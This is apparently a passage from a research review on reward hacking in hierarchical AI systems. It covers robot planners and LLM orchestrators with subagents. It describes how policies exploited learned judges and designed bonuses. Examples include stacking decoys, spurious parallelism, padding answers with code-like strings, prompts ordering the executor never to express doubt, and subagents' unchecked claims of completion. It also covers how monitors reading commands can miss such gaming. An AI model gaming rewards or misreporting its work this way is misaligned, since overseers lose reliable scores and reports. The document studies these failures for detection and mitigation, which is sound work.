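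The stacking task was the strictest test. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer gave a higher score to a cube stacked from the second position, whether it was the target or a near-red decoy. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training the whole policy on Robometer.

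| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Predicted effect | Decoy stacked before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | .67 | .55 | More decoys stacked | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | .52 | .73 | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys in different attempts | about .45 | .67 | No increase | 18% | 0% |

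All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks that training on Robometer had made more common. In the other two, training on Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 per cent. A policy that learns to take the cube from the second position explains the first two results. The reward reinforced that choice, which helped or harmed depending on where the cubes were placed. A planner's command could likewise be harmless in one scene and produce false positives in another.

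The third arrangement has the target first, like the one that failed, but the blue decoy changed the result. Robometer gave stacked blue cubes low scores, and the policy chose much the same position whichever decoy was present. Taking the cube from the first position scored better on average across both decoys. A calculation that treated each decoy colour separately would have wrongly predicted that the target would make up a smaller share of the stacked cubes with the near-red decoy.

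The check's result thus depends on knowing which attempts the failure can replace. Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts on the drawer task, but only with correct stacks on the stacking task. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks averaged .52 and all attempts .34, so comparing them with all attempts would have raised a false alarm. Engineers need some understanding of how the policy makes its choices before they can pick the right comparison.

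The check was right in all nine whole-policy experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it, although they made two of the predictions after training. Those experiments covered only two tasks and one kind of failure. To use the check, someone must also name the failure in advance, and the starting policy must already produce it often enough to give a reliable average. A planner that seldom issues the harmful command at first could pass the check and still learn to use that command later.

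On a physical robot, a person can label the videos. On the 120 hardware trials of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of .59, compared with .34 for successes and .10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

### Changing the reward

Gentler optimisation did not prevent the problem. In the whole-policy runs that started from the selectors' frozen policy, wrong-object failures had already risen by the first evaluation, a quarter of the way through training, and kept rising. Luo and colleagues also considered subtracting the score an attempt received under an instruction naming the other drawer. That would have made the reward worse, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes about 80 per cent of the time.

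One remedy that worked was a success verifier, a small classifier trained on outcome labels from the simulator. The drawer verifier was trained on 384 labelled attempts and judged each new one from the policy's own camera features. When Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the verifier's estimate of success, the selector in GRPO 1 succeeded in 56 of 64 attempts and had no wrong-object failures. The verifier alone led to 55 successes, so Robometer contributed almost nothing. The verifier's training data included attempts by earlier policies optimised against learned rewards, which gave it examples of what such policies tend to do. Collecting those labels takes effort that learned reward models are supposed to save.

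The other remedy needs no labels. Robometer gave wrong-object failures high scores because an object had moved, so Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, they recreated the eight frames with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, but left the robot and the named object as they were in the original frames. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction. If the instruction named the middle drawer and the robot opened the upper one, the new frames showed both drawers closed.

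On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while the mean score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, close to the results of training on true completion. In the first stacking arrangement, ordinary Robometer training had made the robot stack the decoy in 69 per cent of attempts. With the re-rendered scores, none of three runs ended with any wrong stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. The three drawer policies also ran on the physical robot, where they had about the same success rate as ordinary Robometer training but committed wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials instead of 24.2 per cent.

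Two controls help explain why the method works. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still led to 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. The second control was a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. On the drawer task, that rule lowered successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, so the rule withheld reward from nearly every success.

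Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt and move objects independently, which rules it out for training directly on a physical robot. It also hides side effects. If the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a cup that the instruction doesn't name, the new images show the cup standing. It doesn't correct errors about the named object, such as a cube that only appears to be resting on the block. Some tasks also require the robot to move objects that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a lid covering the requested item. Re-rendering would put the lid back, producing an impossible scene that the reward model might score unpredictably.

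## Orchestrators that direct language-model subagents

Unlike the selector in the drawer experiments, which issued noise sequences that no person could read, a language-model orchestrator writes its commands in words and gets written reports back. A subagent can therefore mislead a judge through what it claims as well as what it does. Researchers have trained several orchestrators by reinforcement learning, but mostly on tasks with known answers, where a judge has few chances to err, so these experiments show only parts of the gaming process.

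### From subtask to score

In *Kimi K2.5*, which describes a language model that Moonshot AI released in early 2026, the orchestrator delegates through two tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and the other sends that subagent an assignment. The subagent does the work and returns a single message. A rule or a judge model scores the orchestrator's final answer. During training, the system attempts each task several times and reinforces the orchestrator's choices in attempts that scored above the average for that task.

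The orchestrator receives only a small part of the work. In the Kimi team's tests on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, while each subagent could take 100. Subagents returned their results without the full record of how they got them. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator has to accept much of each report without checking it.

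*Kimi K2.5* includes a run that shows where a convincing report could replace finished work. A user asked for a web page with a timeline of 32 video game recordings, about 40 gigabytes in all, including the moments when the player leveled up. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per recording, and had them save their analyses as files.

If an orchestrator asks for a list of times without requiring a frame to support each one, a subagent can satisfy the assignment with guesses. Errors could also arise in the work itself. One subagent extracted 82 frames from a recording five to eight minutes long, or about one frame every four to six seconds. A notice that stayed on screen for two seconds could fall between frames, and the subagent could still write down a plausible time.

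That subagent then reported that its analysis was complete and listed the files it had created, which shows that the files exist but not that their contents are right. The orchestrator noted in its written reasoning that all the analysis files were there and moved on to choosing clips for the page. An orchestrator that checks no further will copy any errors into the final product. A judge would then score the page, and the criteria for Kimi's judge models include how attractive a product looks. A judge that receives only the page cannot check its times against 40 gigabytes of video. This was a demonstration of the finished system, so it illustrates where errors could enter but is not evidence that they did.

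An assignment can also make a false report harder to write. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to identify a cricket match from a riddle and add up its extras, the runs not credited to any batter. The orchestrator picked five candidate matches and sent each subagent the same checklist, which asked for the number of run-outs, the winner of the toss and other details from the scorecard. A subagent that skipped the work would have had to invent a consistent set of names and numbers. Four subagents ruled out their matches, and the orchestrator reopened the fifth match's scorecard before answering.

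### Kimi K2.5's bonus for delegation

The Kimi team trained the orchestrator with a reward that has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y)$$

PARL, the team's method, stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, the second rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish, and the last, *r*_perf, scores how well the solution *y* answers the task *x*. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the first two terms.

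The first bonus addresses what the team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing all the work itself. A likely reason is that an untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so attempts without subagents score higher at first. Training then makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator gets too little practice to improve at it.

Rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents leads to a new problem, which *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator can collect the bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The paper describes this as reward hacking but gives no figures for how often it occurred. Engineers designed the bonus, so it was not the score of a learned judge. It correctly detected that the orchestrator had created subagents, but rewarding that was a mistake. The exploit therefore did not depend on a quirk in the subagents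 or an error in a reward model.

The finish reward, which is meant to prevent this padding, discourages an orchestrator from creating subagents for work that they cannot complete, but it still rewards trivial subtasks. Suppose one orchestrator divides a research question into three hard subtasks, of which two finish, while another creates fifty subagents and asks each to repeat a word. The first has a finish rate of 67 per cent and the second 100 per cent, so the second earns more from both bonuses. If a subtask counts as finished whenever the subagent returns a message, a false claim of completion would also earn the finish reward.

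The team also limits the length of an attempt, which it measures in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

An attempt has *T* stages. In each stage, the orchestrator takes *S*_main steps, usually one, and may start subagents that work in parallel. The stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the subagent that takes the most steps. If the orchestrator takes one step and its subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two parallel halves of 15 steps each would reduce this to 16. Adding fifty subagents that take one step each would leave it at 31 but raise the total number of steps from 53 to 103.

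A limit on critical steps therefore rewards useful division of work but not padding. It does not penalize padding either, because trivial subagents add no critical steps as long as a slower one is running. An orchestrator can still gain from trivial subagents while the two bonuses are in force.

The team's last safeguard is to reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training. By the end, the reward depends only on the quality of the solution, so padding earns no reward. But an orchestrator that has already learned to pad faces little pressure to stop unless the extra subagents make its answers worse or use up some limit.

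Removing a bonus in this way works because the bonus was only a temporary aid. It would not fix the errors of a learned judge, because the judge's score would be part of *r*_perf, the term that remains. The Kimi team used rules to score outcomes on tasks with checkable solutions. It used judge models for general-purpose tasks, and also added them to verified rewards for search and coding agents, with several alternative sets of criteria to make hacking harder. On BrowseComp, which has known answers, the trained system reached 78.4 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for the same model working alone, so any padding the orchestrator learned did not prevent a large real improvement.

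### Other ways to earn reward without helping

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 works, including training methods, benchmarks and industrial systems. An orchestration trace is a record of which agent created which subagent, what messages passed between them and how the orchestrator combined the results. Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking that recur in teams of agents. Each has appeared in published work, and Zhang writes that researchers have directly measured at least two of them, but the list does not show which ones.

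| Failure | What happens | Evidence or response that Zhang cites |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The orchestrator creates idle subagents to earn a bonus for parallel work | Kimi's finish reward and critical-steps measure |
| Free-riding | One subagent contributes almost nothing but shares the reward equally | Methods that estimate each agent's contribution |
| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge scores them | Observed in systems where agents debate |
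| Tool-spam | Agents make redundant tool calls because successful calls earn reward | Rewards for tool use that depend on the final outcome |
| Verifier collusion | The judge and the trained agents come from the same model family and drift together until the score means little | Benchmarks that test judges for such drift |

Zhang calls spurious parallelism "pseudo-parallelism". Zhang describes Kimi's bonus as a reward for real speed that padding could not earn, but the Kimi team describes it as a reward for creating subagents.

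A second list covers five failures in learning to orchestrate. The first is serial collapse, which Zhang warns can return as the bonuses shrink. An orchestrator can also send nearly every subtask to one subagent that is slightly better than the others, or inflate its messages when a judge scores each one. In what Zhang calls aggregation leakage, the orchestrator copies a subagent's summary word for word into the main record, which looks like progress but adds no new information. The fifth failure occurs when engineers train an orchestrator with one team size and deploy it with another.

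Communication padding and verifier collusion are the closest of these to gaming a learned reward model, because both involve a judge that scores text. Neither requires a separate executor with a quirk. Such a quirk could still be more useful to an orchestrator if the judge and subagent come from the same model family, since the judge may rate the subagent's false statements as plausible.

### A judge that accepted code as an answer

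*ARE* (2025) provides the clearest case of a language-model agent learning to fool a judge. The paper presents a platform for testing agents in simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. A verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded by comparing the agent's actions with a reference list, using a language model to judge parts whose wording can vary, such as the text of a message.

In early experiments, the researchers used this verifier's result as a training reward. The agent found a weakness in search tasks, where the only state-changing action a successful attempt needs is sending the answer to the user. It learned to fill its answers with strings that resembled increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass wrong answers.

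In the published example, the agent had to find the contact who appeared most often in the user's calendar. Its message began like a normal answer, with a heading for the most common contact, but had a long block of template code with nested conditions where the name should have been. A person would have rejected it at a glance, so a judge can rate an answer as successful even when people would not.

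The researchers added a task-independent check on the style of the answer, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, the verifier had a precision of 99 per cent on 450 human-labelled attempts, meaning that 99 per cent of the attempts it passed were real successes. *Gaia2* (2026), which repeats the account of the exploit, also describes tests that alter correct actions in known ways to see whether the verifier detects the changes.

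The experiment used a single agent that wrote its own answers, so it shows a policy learning to exploit a judge's blind spot, but not a planner doing so through an executor. This distinction is harder to draw with language models than with robots. A robot's planner cannot move the arm itself, but an orchestrator usually writes the final answer, so it could insert confusing code directly. It could also ask a subagent for a format that the subagent tends to fill with broken code, then paste the result into the answer. Training would reinforce whichever reliable method the orchestrator happened to try first.

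### Poor delegation that resembles gaming

An orchestrator can produce idle subagents and false claims of completion without any reward for doing so. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three commercial coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) on 354 programming tasks, once with subagents and once without. In the 1,062 runs where subagents were available, they found 804 coordination failures, spread over 650 runs.

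Some of these failures look much like spurious parallelism. In 47 instances, subagents worked in parallel while the part of the task that mattered proceeded one step at a time. For example, Kimi Code had to rebuild a program that highlights text in log files. It assigned 17 subagents to investigate the program's behaviour and none to write the replacement. The run ended while the main agent was still planning, and the result passed 0 of 785 tests. In another 154 instances, the main agent launched so many subagents that they used up the time or resources needed for essential work.

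Other subagents never finished. Kimi Code divided the rebuilding of a tool for biological sequences among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to return. It mistakenly assumed that each could run for two hours, although the whole task had a 40-minute limit. As a result, only two had returned when time ran out, and the rebuilt tool passed 92 of 440 tests. Ending a subagent before it had finished was one of the most common patterns, with 128 instances.

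Unsupported claims of success were much rarer. Li and colleagues recorded 18 instances in which the main agent declared a task complete without fully checking the combined result. These came from at most 1.7 per cent of the runs, since a run could contain more than one failure. In one instance, the agent compared a translated program's normal output with the original's but ignored the error messages, although it knew that its version had simplified them. A judge that read only the closing statement might have accepted the claim.

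Such a habit counts as gaming only if it raises the score that the system trains on and training makes it more common. The run with 17 investigators does not meet the first condition if the score comes from the official tests, because it earned nothing. Li and colleagues compared finished products with and without subagents, not models before and after training, so their results cannot show whether any reward encouraged these failures. An engineer who finds padding or a false report in a single run therefore has to look at earlier stages of training before calling it reward hacking.

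### Frozen and jointly trained subagents

Whether the subagents are frozen or trained affects credit assignment, the problem of deciding which choices deserve credit for a result. The Kimi team froze them because the correctness of the final answer does not show how well each subagent worked. Zhang calls freezing the cheapest and most common arrangement. Freezing still leaves open whether a successful attempt needed the subagents, because a single attempt does not show what would have happened without them.

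Freezing the subagents limits the orchestrator, like the robot's selector, to exploiting what they already tend to produce, in this case false reports. But it also keeps those tendencies the same throughout training, which gives the orchestrator time to learn them. The Kimi team starts with small subagents and later replaces them with larger ones. After that change, only quirks that both models share would still be useful for gaming the reward.

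In joint training, the executor learns too. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained one language model to fill both roles. At each turn, it decides whether to keep its current subgoal, writes a new one if necessary and then chooses an action. They give separate credit for each kind of decision. For subgoals and actions, the credit is

$$A^{\text{high}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s, o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s], \qquad A^{\text{low}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s, o, a] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s, o]$$

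*G* is the total reward from that point on, *s* is the situation when the model picks a new subgoal, *o* is the subgoal, and *a* is the action. A subgoal gets credit for raising the expected reward above the average for the situation. An action gets credit for raising it further, given the subgoal.

Peng and colleagues used rewards from the simulated environments rather than a learned judge. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, their larger model succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for the best earlier method. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the figures were 83.3 and 75.2 per cent, so precise credit assignment helped when the reward was accurate.

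If the reward came from a fallible judge, the same precision would reinforce false reports. Suppose the average score in some situation is .4, and it rises to .6 when the planner chooses the subgoal "confirm that the tests pass". The executor then writes a confirmation without running the tests, and the judge scores it 1. The subgoal receives a credit of .2 and the false confirmation receives .4. Training could reinforce only the choice of subgoal if the executor were frozen, but joint training also makes the executor more likely to skip the tests, so an occasional quirk could become regular.

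Wu and colleagues compared frozen and trained subagents directly. They started each training run from the same model, which filled both roles, and used the same data. A judge model compared each final answer with a known correct one and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. For each question, the system made four attempts. The credit for attempt *j* was

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

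where *R* stands for the rewards of the four attempts and std for their standard deviation. (The method adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If two attempts are correct and two are wrong, the correct ones get a credit of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

The simplest form of joint training gives every subagent the credit of the whole attempt. A subagent that misled the orchestrator then gets +1 if the orchestrator recovered and answered correctly, and a subagent that found useful evidence gets −1 if the orchestrator ignored it. To correct this, Wu and colleagues had a second judge label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. This judge received the assignment, the report, excerpts of what the subagent's tools had returned and the correct answer. The label then filtered the credit:

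$$g(c, A) = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the report is helpful} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it is harmful} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the misleading report in a correct attempt and the useful report in a wrong one would both get 0. The orchestrator always keeps the unfiltered credit. The table shows the BrowseComp results, with each label given as a share of all reports.

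| Training | Correct answers, per cent | Helpful reports, per cent | Harmful reports, per cent | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both, shared credit | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both, filtered credit | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

When only the orchestrator was trained, harmful reports became slightly less common, so it did not learn to draw more misleading reports out of its fixed subagents. This is reassuring only for rewards that check the final answer against a known one, because a misleading report seldom helps produce a matching answer. The incentive could be different with a judge that had no correct answer to consult.

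Shared credit raised the proportion of harmful reports by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The proportion of helpful reports changed more, falling from 27.1 to 21.2 per cent, which fits the concern that shared credit punishes good work in failed attempts. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so a team that monitored only final answers would have seen little sign that the reports had become less useful.

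The filter adds a second judge that subagents could learn to fool, but it limits what they would gain. A false "helpful" label protects a subagent from blame in a failed attempt but adds nothing in a successful one, where a neutral report already receives full positive credit. The filter also gives a subagent no reward when the attempt as a whole earns none. But its accuracy depends partly on having a correct answer, and many open-ended tasks have none.

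### No direct demonstration

None of these studies shows an orchestrator learning to draw convincing but false reports from its subagents because a learned judge rewards them. Neither of Zhang's lists of failures includes such a case. The Kimi orchestrator had frozen subagents and an exploitable reward, but the exploit involved a designed bonus rather than a learned judge. The agent in *ARE* exploited a learned judge but had no subagents. Wu and colleagues trained an orchestrator over fixed subagents and measured how misleading the subagents' reports were, but they rewarded answers that matched a reference.

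An experiment that combined these parts would also have to rule out that the orchestrator was fooling the judge with its own writing. After training, the experimenters could replace the subagents with others that lack the suspected quirk, leaving the orchestrator and judge unchanged. If the judge's false positives became much rarer, the orchestrator had probably been relying on the quirk. If they remained just as common, it had probably learned to mislead the judge on its own, or the new subagents shared whatever fault it was exploiting.

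## Whether the gaming can be read in the commands

Orchestrators and most planners that direct a VLA write their commands in ordinary sentences, so an engineer could look for gaming by reading what a trained planner writes. The evidence suggests that this works when the planner openly requests something that only looks like success, but works much less well when the command is sensible and the failure comes from the executor.

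In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied open requests of this kind. They kept a language model's parameters fixed and varied only its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task, to find the prompt that scored highest under a deliberately flawed reward.

### Searching for the highest-scoring prompt

In the search method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), one language model (the executor) does the tasks and another (the optimiser) rewrites the executor's system prompt.

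GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which starts with one. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool and runs the executor with it on ten training tasks. The optimiser reads the prompt, the tasks, the executor's answers and their scores, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt raises the average score on the same ten tasks, GEPA tries it on 50 validation tasks and adds it to the pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that have the best score on at least one validation task, and it favours those that lead on many. This stops a single early success from taking over the search. After a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

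The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the optimiser was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. The optimisers seemed reluctant to propose reward hacks, so three of the four versions of the method included an explicit request for them. Two of those three also gave the optimiser answers from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

### Three flawed rewards

GEPA optimised a proxy reward in each of three settings, and the researchers measured a true reward separately.

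| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Giving the hinted answer if there is a hint, otherwise the correct one | Giving the correct answer | Giving the hinted wrong answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agreeing with trusting users, giving sound answers to sceptical ones | Giving sound answers to everyone | Agreeing with a trusting user's delusion |
| Word Chain | A judge's score after reading the whole answer | Average of the judge's score without the commentary and a score for real self-criticism | Offering no unqualified self-criticism |

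Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint that points to a wrong answer. In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false beliefs, such as that a planted device listens to their thoughts. Notes on their earlier conversations show whether they follow AI advice uncritically.

In Word Chain, the executor must connect two words through set phrases and then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. GPT-5 mini judges the links. A chain of two words scores 1, each further word subtracts 0.1, and any invalid link makes the score 0.

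Only Word Chain has a judge that the executor can mislead. A program scores Hinted MMLU by comparing letters, and the judge in Targeted Sycophancy correctly measures agreement, which the designers chose to reward. The Word Chain judge is supposed to assess the links, but the executor's comments on its own work can sway it. If the executor honestly lists flaws, the judge may reject a link it would otherwise have accepted.

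### How often the prompts contained the hack

Biddulph and Carroll first measured how often the executor hacked with each prompt, counting only the tasks where hacking was possible. For every answer that hacked, they used GPT-5 to check whether the system prompt contained an instruction to do so. The share of hacked answers whose prompt contained one is the recall of a monitor that reads prompts. They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning on the same rewards, and applied the check to the reasoning it wrote before each answer. The AI judges used for these measurements agreed with two human annotators on 88 per cent of labels.

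In all three settings, among models that hacked often, the prompts contained the hack more consistently than the written reasoning did. The gap was largest in Word Chain, where recall at hacking rates above 60 per cent was .93 for prompts from the versions that asked for hacks and .01 for the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. One prompt told the executor to state "Valid." confidently for each link and never to express doubt. It earned a mean proxy reward of .63 but a true reward of .24.

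Asking the optimiser for hacks probably made some of them easier to read. Without that request, only one Word Chain run hacked more than 60 per cent of the time, and recall for its prompts was .32. In Hinted MMLU the request made almost no difference. The comparison with reinforcement learning also favours prompts by design, because the researchers chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them first. The researchers estimate that replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge would raise recall for the most frequent hackers trained by reinforcement learning in Targeted Sycophancy from .45 to about .75, which is still below the figure for prompts.

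Reinforcement learning reached a higher reward than any prompt in two of the three settings, though it needed 20 to 160 times as many answers from the executor. A search over prompts can therefore miss exploits that heavier training would find.

Reading a prompt also makes it possible to edit out the hack. Given a description of the specific hack, Gemini 3 Pro removed the relevant passages from Word Chain prompts, which cut the hacking rate from 47 to 25 per cent and raised the true reward from .39 to .49. With only a general definition of reward hacking, it left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", and the hacking rate fell only to 43 per cent. Gemini lacked the information that every user asks for a critique. Anyone who reads a planner's commands likewise needs to see the original task. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific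 description.

### How far this resembles a trained planner

The optimiser is much like a planner, because it writes commands for a frozen executor and those commands are selected by score. Word Chain therefore shows that a search over commands alone can find and exploit a judge's weakness. It does not show a search exploiting an executor quirk, because the fault was in the command and the executor mostly did what the prompt told it to do.

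The optimiser's parameters never change, so everything the search has learned has to be in the prompt. In Targeted Sycophancy, the optimised prompts often spelled out the whole hack, including how to recognise a trusting user. A trained planner instead stores what it has learned in its parameters and writes a separate command for each situation. If it had learned the same hack, it might write "build on the user's idea" for a trusting user and "explain the evidence" for a sceptical one. Either command would look reasonable alone, so an engineer would have to compare commands across many users to notice the pattern.

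In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model that is closer to a planner. It reads ten attempts by a frozen executor at one kind of task and writes a prompt to correct the mistakes. The prompts are easy to read. One contains instructions not to use words such as "probably" or "maybe" and to assume that every problem is solvable.

In Word Chain, the instruction not to express doubt was the hack. Here it could not have raised the score of a wrong answer, because a program checked the final answers. The same instruction can be gaming under one reward and an honest attempt to improve the work under another, so a reader also needs to know how the system calculates its score.

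### A readable command with a hidden purpose

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an instruction that was easy to read but whose effect was easy to misjudge. In Wahi's systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another that reviewed contracts and compliance documents. For part of the score, a judge compared the reviewer's explanation of each problem with a human expert's.

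The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser exploited this by changing the prompt so that the reviewer began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the reviewer was no more precise in identifying defects. A person reading the new prompt would have seen an instruction to use standard vocabulary, which is normal for a compliance report.

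The size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi reports single runs, and the compliance test sets had only 9 to 19 cases each. If the 23.1 per cent figure comes from one of those sets, it must be 3 of 13. No number of passes out of 13 gives 80 per cent, so the two rates may cover different cases.

Wahi's later system included a model that read each proposed change and could reject it. Six changes passed this review and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. They show how poorly the text of an instruction predicts what an executor will do with it, although they were not cases of gaming, since the score fell. Wahi also points out that two identical rules can have different origins. A limit on contract length might come from a published standard, or the optimiser might have inferred it from three test cases that happened to fail.

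Reading does catch some faults. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unusable, so the software silently substituted a middling score of 3 everywhere, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The automatic selection promoted the prompt, and only a human audit caught the fault.

### Innocent commands

A command need not mention a failure that the executor already tends to produce. Biddulph and Carroll found this in an earlier version of Word Chain, which asked for a critical assessment but did not demand a list of flaws. The executor rarely criticised itself whatever its system prompt contained, so the optimised prompts did not need to forbid criticism. Biddulph (2026) suggests in an accompanying post, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, that measuring whether a reward encourages hacking may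 require a model that does not already hack. A planner that commands a frozen executor cannot switch to such a model.

In the same early version, some optimised prompts told the executor never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long, which was hard to do together. The executor typically used a weak link and did not acknowledge it. This comes close to the full process of gaming, because the executor regularly departed from the prompt and the result suited a judge that its comments could sway. But Biddulph and Carroll give it only as an example, and do not measure how often it happened or how much it raised the score.

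They also found prompts that encouraged hacking indirectly. Describing the executor as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script made it copy answers from the script more often. Telling it to use jargon such as "Quantum" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. They expect a careful reader to find such phrases odd. That seems plausible for one prompt, but less so for the thousands of short commands a planner may issue.

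Gaming can be even harder to spot in commands to robots, because small changes of wording can alter what a VLA does. Someone reading "Move the lemon to the plate" can't tell that this particular executor lets go early when a command contains the word "move".

### Comparing the command with the behaviour

Engineers can look for an executor quirk by comparing each command with what the executor did, without using the score. If a planner asks a subagent to run the tests and the log contains no test run, the mismatch is visible even when the final report looks convincing. A mismatch is more suspicious if it is common among high-scoring attempts and becomes more frequent during training.

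The comparison also helps with false alarms. A monitor that read only the prompts would have overestimated the hacking in Hinted MMLU, where 30 of the 56 prompts that produced little hacking contained an instruction to hack. Most of these told the executor to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user's message asked it not to rely on that answer, and the executor often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll tested one such prompt without the user's request, the average proxy reward rose from .69 to .87.

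If the planner asks for the wrong thing and the executor complies, as in Word Chain, the command and the behaviour match, so engineers also have to compare the command with the original task. They need evidence the reward model didn't have, such as another camera angle or the subagent's tool log, because a checker that sees the same eight frames as the reward model may miss the same things. They should also keep the checker's output out of the training reward, since a planner that loses reward for suspicious commands may learn to write ones that look less suspicious.

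### Swapping the executor or rewording the command

Engineers can test whether any planner's gain depends on an executor quirk by replacing the executor, as they could for an orchestrator, or by paraphrasing the command for the same executor. Either way, they measure how much more proxy reward a command the planner has come to prefer earns than the original task instruction, before and after the change. If they also check the true outcome of each attempt, the combined results point to the likely cause.

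| Proxy gain after the change | True success after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Rises or stays the same | The command relied on a quirk that fooled the reward model |
| Disappears | Falls | The command was honest wording that suited this executor |
| Remains | Better than with the original instruction | The command improved the work |
| Remains | No better than with the original instruction | The command asks for the appearance of success, or both executors share the quirk |

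In the three-command example, suppose an engineer paraphrases B, the command that triggers the quirk, and the executor treats the new wording like A. The mean score then falls from .635 to .455, while the success rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Fifty attempts with each wording would usually be enough to detect both changes, because the standard errors would be about .04 for the difference in score and 9 percentage points for the difference in success rate.

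It is essential to check the true outcomes because honest gains can also disappear when the executor changes. On a set of puzzles, the prompt writer that Singhal and colleagues trained raised the accuracy of its training executor by 16.8 points and of a larger model from the same family by 12.3. With four models from outside that family, the average change ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.4, even though the prompt writer produced new prompts from each model's own mistakes. A program checked the answers, so fooling a judge cannot explain the missing gains.

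A more capable executor may also have less to gain. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) trained a small model to write advice for a frozen executor on each task. On translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. The same advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, but GPT-5 was already close to a human expert's 51.6. On tax calculations, where there was more room to improve, advice added 12 points to GPT-4.1 mini's score and more than 18 to GPT-5.2's. Swapping executors is therefore easiest to interpret when both start at a similar level.

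Paraphrases have a similar problem, because a VLA may fail on a harmless synonym. Engineers should try several paraphrases and look at the results together. None of these studies applied the test to a planner that had gamed a learned reward model, so the test's error rate is unknown.

### Commands without words

Some planners send commands that contain no words. The selector in the drawer experiments chose among noise sequences, which nobody could read or paraphrase and which would have no meaning for a different robot policy. Other planners send embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a goal inside a neural network. Engineers can still compare the behaviour with the original task, but they would have to interpret the network's internal activity to learn anything from the command itself.

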